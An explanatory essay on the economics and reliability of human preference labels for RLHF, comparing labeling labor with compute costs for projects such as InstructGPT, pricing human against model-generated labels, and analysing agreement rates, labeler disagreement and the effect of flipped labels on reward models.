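Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for learning from demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning, which would have cost $41,000 to $83,000 in total. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost $2.3 million to $4.7 million.

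| Pay per hour | 20,000 hours of labor | Relative to fine-tuning compute | Relative to GPT-3's original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $145,000 | 1.7 to 3.5 times | 3% to 6% |
| $15 | $300,000 | 3.6 to 7.3 times | 6% to 13% |
| $20 | $400,000 | 4.8 to 9.8 times | 9% to 17% |

The top row is the best comparison with 2017 because both use the minimum wage. The ratio of labor cost to computing cost rose from 1.4 to between 1.7 and 3.5. The 2020 Reddit project falls in a similar range. Reinforcement learning for its larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or $11,500 at $1.50 per GPU-hour, and 2,000 to 5,000 hours of labor at the minimum wage would have cost 1.3 to 3.1 times that. Feedback therefore did not become cheaper relative to the training run that used it, and probably became somewhat more expensive.

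It is fairly certain that labor cost more than a single fine-tuning run. At $15 an hour, the two would be equal only if a petaflop/s-day cost $4,600, several times either estimate. The increase since 2017 is less certain, because it disappears if a petaflop/s-day cost more than about $1,550. At Amazon's standard V100 price of about $3 an hour and the speed Lambda assumed, the increase would become a decrease.

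The comparison also counts only one training run of each kind, and OpenAI did many more. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates (settings for how strongly each example changes the model) when training the largest model on demonstrations, and they also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks for comparison. If all the experiments added up to five times the computing of the final runs, the cost of labor at $15 an hour would fall to between 0.7 and 1.5 times the cost of computing. The 2017 estimate also covers one run, but each human-labeled run that year needed its own labels, whereas OpenAI could reuse InstructGPT's labels.

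The ratio of labor cost to computing cost rises further if the computing spent on GPT-3's original training data is left out. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in text from that data, using eight examples for every answer the model wrote, or about two million in all. If each example filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, they would total about four billion tokens. GPT-3's original training covered about 300 billion tokens, so these examples would need about 1.4% of its computing, or around 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. Learning from the labelers' work would then have used only about 14 petaflop/s-days, and labor at $15 an hour would have cost more than 15 times as much as that computing.

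### Labor against the cost of the original model

Labor cost a small fraction as much as GPT-3's pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, under every assumption in the table. At $15 an hour, labor would have matched the cost of pretraining only if a petaflop/s-day had cost $82, about an eighth of the lower estimate. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that alignment cost little compared with pretraining. OpenAI stated that fine-tuning used less than 2% of GPT-3's compute, but with labor included, fine-tuning would have cost about 5% to 19% as much as pretraining.

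This comparison doesn't apply to the 2017 project, because its programs were trained from scratch. Feedback later looked cheap largely because companies were applying it to models that were already very expensive. OpenAI had also already paid for GPT-3 and was selling it, so the practical choice was between buying feedback and training a larger model. Compared with training a larger model, 20,000 hours of labeling was good value, since labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to GPT-3.

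*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) compares the cost of computing with the value of a different kind of human labor, writing the training text. It estimates what that writing would have cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the estimate was at least ten times the cost of the training run. It was about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3. Companies pay RLHF labelers but almost never paid these writers, so the figures don't show that human data dominated any company's budget.

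### Costs outside the estimates

Multiplying labelers' hours by their wages leaves out the cost of the researchers, who are paid much more per hour. InstructGPT's 20,000 hours of labeling amount to about ten years of full-time work for one person. If the paper's 20 authors had each spent six months on the project, they would have worked about as many hours as the labelers.

Evaluation can need as many judgments as training, as it did in the 2019 summarization project. InstructGPT's test set had 3,196 prompts, and labelers had more answers to judge with each new model. OpenAI's total for InstructGPT probably includes some evaluation work, but the 2017 estimate includes only training labels.

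Screening and discarded work raise the cost of each usable label. If a project pays for 100 labels and discards 20, each remaining label costs 25% more than the price paid per label.

Only Anthropic's red-teaming study gives both the cost of labeling and a rough total cost for the project. The labelers' pay was at most about a tenth of that total, even though the project consisted largely of collecting human data.

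### What labelers earned

Reliable information about pay is scarce. OpenAI did not publish a rate for its Reddit or InstructGPT labelers. The clearest figures are for Anthropic's red-teamers, who could earn $15 to $20 an hour.

Accounts of ChatGPT's training often mention a much lower figure, less than $2 an hour. It comes from a January 2023 TIME investigation of work that Kenyan employees of the outsourcing company Sama did for OpenAI. They read passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and labeled them by type, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. TIME reported that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts.

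The Kenyan workers classified passages rather than choosing between a model's answers, so they were not doing preference labeling. Ouyang and colleagues describe the InstructGPT labelers as mostly living in the United States or Southeast Asia. None of those who gave a nationality in a survey was Kenyan, though only 19 people responded. Applying the Kenyan wage to InstructGPT's 20,000 hours would put the labor cost at no more than $40,000 and wrongly suggest that it was below the estimated cost of the fine-tuning compute.

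Under the Sama contracts, the client paid at least six times as much for an hour of labeling as the worker received. OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's labelers through Scale AI, so its labeling costs may also have been well above their wages. If it paid $30 for each hour that earned a labeler $15, the labor would have cost $600,000. That is 7 to 15 times the cost of the fine-tuning compute, and 13% to 26% of the cost of GPT-3's original compute.

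### Human and model prices since 2023

After InstructGPT, researchers increasingly compared the price of a human label with the price of asking a language model for one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this for OpenAI's Reddit summaries using list prices from 2023. Google Cloud's labeling service charged about 11 cents for every 50 words, and a post with two summaries averaged 304 words:

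(304 / 50) × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

For the same comparison, GPT-4 would read 830 tokens of instructions and text and write 61 tokens of reasoning. It would do this twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because models tend to favor an answer for its position:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06

At these prices, labeling all 64,832 of OpenAI's comparisons would cost about $43,000 with people and $3,900 with GPT-4. In both cases, most of the cost is for reading. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 304 words in 76 seconds, so Google's price works out to about $32 an hour. That presumably includes the company's overhead and profit as well as the labeler's pay. Lee and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out the cost of training the labelers and setting up the model.

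A cheaper label is a saving only if it is about as useful. In the study, people liked the summaries trained on model labels and those trained on human labels equally well. The reward model trained on human labels was better at predicting human choices, at 79% against 74%, but this did not lead to better summaries. (The model labels in the experiment came from Google's PaLM 2, so the GPT-4 price is only a guide to what they cost.)

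*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) put the cost of a human-labeled pair at 10 to 70 cents. Fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At those prices, the labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without extra pay, so the project's accounts omit that labor. The annotators could use search engines and chatbots to check facts or code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The price is therefore for labeling with help from a model, which OpenAI's labelers in 2020 did not use.

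*Skywork-Reward-V2* recommends paying for both human and model labels. Its sample budget of $50,000 assumes 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a model label guided by human examples, and 1 cent for an automatic check. It suggests buying 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels, then checking several million more pairs. But the labels alone would use up the $50,000, and the checks would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

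*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher price for human labels, $1.30 per pair, based on dividing the $60,000 that Anthropic paid its red-teamers by about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. But each sample was a conversation with about four comparisons, so the price per comparison was about 38 cents. The paper puts the price of a synthetic pair, where models both write and judge the texts, at 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries.

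| Work | Human price per comparison | Model price per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | 0.7 cents, at minimum wage | |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 46 cents to $1.16, at $15 an hour | |
| WebGPT, 2021 | $2.50, at $15 an hour | |
| Anthropic's red-teaming, 2022 | 38 to 48 cents | |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | 67 cents | 6 cents |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | 10 to 70 cents | Often 10 to 100 times cheaper than human labels |
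| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | $1.30, or about 38 cents after the correction | 1 to 2 cents |

For text, prices for human labeling show no clear trend and vary more with the task than with the year. The price of model labeling fell by at least two thirds from 2023 to 2026, even though the 2026 price also covers writing the texts and collecting 32 votes on each pair instead of two.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared the results of spending the same amount on human and synthetic data. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then directly on the comparisons. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. They priced human comparisons at $1.30 each, so $1,000 bought only 769, too few to make much difference. For helpfulness, 10,000 human comparisons, at $13,000, produced better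 results than any amount of synthetic data for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting the money between the two kinds did not help.

At 38 cents each, those 10,000 comparisons would cost about $3,800. Human data would still cost roughly ten times as much as the synthetic data that came close to it, but the gap would be less than a third of the gap implied by the study's figures.

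The summarization result also mixes the effect of who judged the summaries with the effect of who wrote them. The human comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 dataset, in which Reddit users and older models had written the summaries. A much newer model wrote the summaries for the synthetic comparisons. Since training began by imitating the preferred summaries, the human-labeled data may have done worse because its summaries were worse, even if people had judged them well. A language model also decided which results were better. To measure the value of human judgments today, researchers would need to have people and models label the same new outputs, then compare the trained models at each level of spending.

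## What the agreement checks show and what they miss

The price of a label is hard to interpret without knowing how good the label is. For most of these projects, the main published measure of quality is an agreement rate, and the rates come from different tasks, pairs of people and scoring rules.

### Correcting for chance

Guessing produces more agreement on pairs than on choices among four. The usual correction measures how far the observed rate lies between chance and perfect agreement:

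corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The 38% agreement on four-way Reddit choices in 2019 becomes (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.17, and the 77% on Reddit pairs in 2020 becomes 0.54. The margins of error, about 0.07 and 0.04 on this scale, are much too small to explain the difference. The same correction gives these results for the other projects:

| Project | Who is compared | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
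|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2019 | An author and a labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | An author and a labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, one supervised model | A researcher and a labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, training data | A researcher and a labeler | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Two labelers | Nearly 80% | 50% | About 0.6 |
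| WebGPT, 2021 | A researcher and a labeler | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT, 2022, training labelers | Two labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022, held-out labelers | Two labelers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | A researcher and a worker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The correction assumes that people who guess choose each option equally often. But two labelers who each picked the left-hand answer 70% of the time without reading would agree on 58% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic of this kind, instead estimates chance agreement from how often each person gives each answer.

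Even the corrected figures can't be used to rank the projects by quality, because difficulty alone can move them further than most of the gaps in the table. In 2020, agreement between researchers and labelers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 85% on the easiest, or 0.30 to 0.70 after correction, though this was partly because the labelers differed too. The figures also depend on how ties were treated. Stiennon and colleagues left them out, while the WebGPT team counted many of them as half an agreement. The InstructGPT and book-summary rows compare labelers only with one another, not with researchers. The 77% for 2020 covers only summaries from one supervised model, and the average for the training data was four points lower.

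### A simple model of labeling mistakes

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each person picks it with probability p, and that one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the 2020 training data. Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.72 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.83

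So an agreement rate of 72%, which sounds poor, is what one would expect from labelers who are right five times out of six. The model also predicts how much a majority vote should help. A majority of three is right when all three labelers are right or exactly two are:

0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 ≈ 0.92

If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority and the researcher should agree on about 78% of pairs:

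0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

Stiennon and colleagues observed 77% agreement. On the supervised model's summaries, single labelers matched researchers 78% of the time. The statistical model predicts 84% for a majority of three, which is what the team found for groups of at least three. Adding more votes would soon stop helping, though. Even a perfect set of labels would match a researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher makes mistakes too.

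The five-point gain from voting also suggests that labelers' choices on disputed pairs contained information. If 44% of pairs were obvious and labelers chose at random on the rest, two people would still agree 72% of the time, as observed, but a majority of three would match a researcher no more often than one labeler does.

### When labelers share a habit

The model assumes the same p for every pair and every person, which is clearly false, but its assumption that labelers make mistakes independently matters more. Suppose that on 10% of pairs every labeler uses the same shortcut, such as rewarding copied text, and gets the answer wrong. On the other 90%, they behave as before. Agreement between labelers rises from 72% to 75%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only agreement, but the share of correct labels falls from 83% to 75%. A majority vote of any size would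 still get the 10% wrong.

The 2019 data allow a rough test for shared habits. In a choice among four, if mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, two equally accurate people agree at a rate of p² + (1 − p)²/3. Agreement between labelers then gives an estimate of their accuracy, agreement between authors gives an estimate of theirs, and the two estimates together predict how often an author and a labeler should agree. Applied to the figures that Ziegler and colleagues published, the method gives:

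| Task | Labelers' accuracy | Authors' accuracy | Predicted author-labeler agreement | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56% | 78% | 47% | 44% ± 5 |
| Reddit summaries | 65% | 77% | 52% | 38% ± 5 |

The assumption that people made mistakes independently fits the sentiment figures well but is off by 14 points for summaries. This supports the suspicion that labelers applied their own standard to summaries, the task on which the models learned to copy. The test can't show which group's standard was unusual, and it used only 100 queries per task. In the 2020 training data, by contrast, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 73% of the time, so there is no sign of two separate standards.

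Habits can also come from the labeling software. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF projects usually assume the interface doesn't affect people's answers, or is designed well enough to get stable answers. If every labeler sees the same screen, they will all share any bias it causes, which will raise their agreement.

### Why the rates cluster near 73%

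Agreement rates between 72% and 74% appear in OpenAI's Reddit, WebGPT and InstructGPT projects, although the tasks ranged from judging two-sentence summaries to checking web research. One likely reason is that OpenAI kept labelers who agreed with its researchers, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on Reddit summaries. Once labelers reach that level, a project has little reason to pay for more training and no easy way to measure further improvement.

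Researchers also tend to collect comparisons between outputs of similar quality, often from the same model, because obvious choices add little to the reward model's training. As the models improve, both outputs in a comparison improve, so the choices stay difficult.

The same agreement rate can therefore describe very different work. In one hypothetical project, half the pairs are clear and half are close. Careful labelers choose correctly on 96% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones, and they agree with each other 72% of the time. In a second project, every pair is clear, but careless labelers choose correctly only 83% of the time, and they also agree 72% of the time. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to report agreement separately by difficulty, as Stiennon and colleagues partly did.

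### Mistakes or differences in taste

The simple model has another interpretation, in which people make no mistakes but have different preferences. If 83% of people prefer one output in every pair and 17% prefer the other, two people drawn at random will agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three will match a fourth person 78% of the time. The 2020 agreement rates fit both interpretations equally well.

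Much technical work treats disagreement as noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a known share ε of the labels is wrong, the corrected penalty for each comparison is:

[(1 − ε) × penalty for the label as given − ε × penalty for the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

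When ε is 17%, the given label has a weight of 1.26 and the reversed label a weight of −0.26. On average, these weights cancel the effect of the wrong labels. The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%, but a single rate for all items is unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and warns that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels and that training the policy then amplifies the errors.

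Other researchers object to calling disagreement noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a decade of language research in which people disagreed because a text was ambiguous or they held different values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing labelers who reflect the people a model will serve and publishing each person's label instead of an average.

The most detailed evidence for this side comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets of open-ended requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, which gave preferences for about 12,000 pairs. (The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out items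 with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from it would be too high.)

Labelers preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighting counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two answers are on the scale, so these values are not directly comparable with the corrected rates above.

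To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes. The main ones were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
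| Mistakes or made-up content in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | None |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labeling errors. The causes they identified are stronger evidence for this than the number of disputed pairs, because mistakes alone could produce that many disputes. If four people are each right 83% of the time, at least one will dissent by mistake on 52% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref. But the causes are the researchers' own interpretation. Their table would list a labeler who always chooses the longer answer to save effort as having a preference about length.

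The study's tests of reward models are stronger evidence. Standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, and the gap between the two scores was slightly worse than guessing at identifying disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. These models were moderately better than guessing at finding disputed pairs, and the best of them predicted people's choices as accurately as the standard models did. A company can therefore keep some information about disagreement without losing accuracy, but it needs several labels per pair to train such a model, and the OpenAI projects mostly paid for only one.

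Coyne argues that the right check depends on the labelers' role. If they stand in for the designers, disagreement is noise. If they report on matters of fact, agreement is some evidence that they are right. But if they represent what the public prefers, or decide on its behalf, there is no reason to expect high agreement. OpenAI's summarization labelers stood in for the researchers, but InstructGPT's labelers are harder to classify because they applied the researchers' instructions to requests from customers with many different aims.

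### Asking the same person twice

Giving a person the same item again can help separate mistakes from stable tastes. People with stable tastes should repeat their answer nearly every time. Under the error model, which assumes fresh mistakes each time, people would repeat their answer only 72% of the time. Most RLHF datasets don't allow this test, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

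In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of similar items in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, 20% of very similar items rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 17% of ratings for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. The researchers conclude that some labels reflect no settled preference, so it doesn't make sense to average them or to preserve them as diversity.

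In PluriHarms, more consistent raters also judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Simple averaging would not remove an error that mostly goes in one direction. However, someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent, which may explain part of the pattern. Scores also vary more easily than choices, and OpenAI stopped using 1-to-10 ratings in 2019 partly because they drifted. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

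### Later studies of Anthropic's labels

Anthropic published the comparisons for its 2022 assistant as a dataset called HH-RLHF, and several groups have since re-examined it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge pairs of replies from the harmlessness data against 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and record which reply, if either, each principle favored. When all the principles that favored a reply favored the same one, the human label was for the other reply 28.9% of the time. The figure for PKU-SafeRLHF, a later safety dataset, was 14.4%.

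Anthropic's workers never saw these principles, and the result depends on GPT-4o's judgment, so 28.9% is not an error rate. Two reward models trained on the same data went against the principles about 22% of the time. If the workers' departures from the principles had all been random mistakes, training should have averaged most of them out. The reward models' rate was still about three-quarters of the workers', which suggests that many of the departures followed a pattern the models could learn, although the models also make errors of their own.

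Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such patterns in seven datasets. They used a small neural network to find how paired replies differed, then measured which differences predicted people's choices. In HH-RLHF, a reply that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often than one that answered directly, after adjusting for length. This fits the earlier finding that Anthropic's reward model scored a confident wrong answer above an admission of ignorance. Two workers who both dislike uncertain answers will agree with each other, which will raise their scores on an agreement check.

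The datasets also contradict one another. HH-RLHF's workers preferred replies that refused violent or illegal requests, while on LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful LMArena examples and greatly improved a reward model's score on a safety test, with no loss of general performance. In doing so, they overruled voters who wanted an answer and had not necessarily misread anything.

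In a third study, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to judge Anthropic's pairs. They matched the original labels only 56.1% of the time, an agreement score of 0.12 after correcting for chance. They judged about 20 pairs each, so they had far less practice than Anthropic's regular workers. Wu also secretly swapped some of their choices and asked them to justify the reply they had rejected, and they failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, but it doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since nobody swaps the choices in ordinary labeling.

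### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then reversed a growing share of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on them. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why accuracy holds up. If 75% of people prefer reply A and 10% of labels are then reversed at random, A still wins 70% of the time:

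0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The reward model still ranks A first, but the score gap it learns falls from 1.10 to 0.85. A project that checks only how often its reward model picks the right reply could therefore miss a substantial loss of information.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 75.7% when half the labels were random. Random labels are right half the time by chance, so about 25% of all the labels were wrong. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, reversing 50% of the labels left no information in them. When Wu used reward models trained on these labels to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the choices were no better than random, even though the scores the models gave their chosen replies kept rising with the number of replies.

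The harm from wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in score, the reward models kept most of what they had learned, but they lost nearly all of it when the 30% with the smallest difference were reversed instead. People also disagree most on close pairs, so paying for second and third opinions on those would probably help more than spreading the same money evenly. Scale AI's checks in 2019 relied on easy benchmark items, so they were weakest on the pairs where mistakes may do the most damage.
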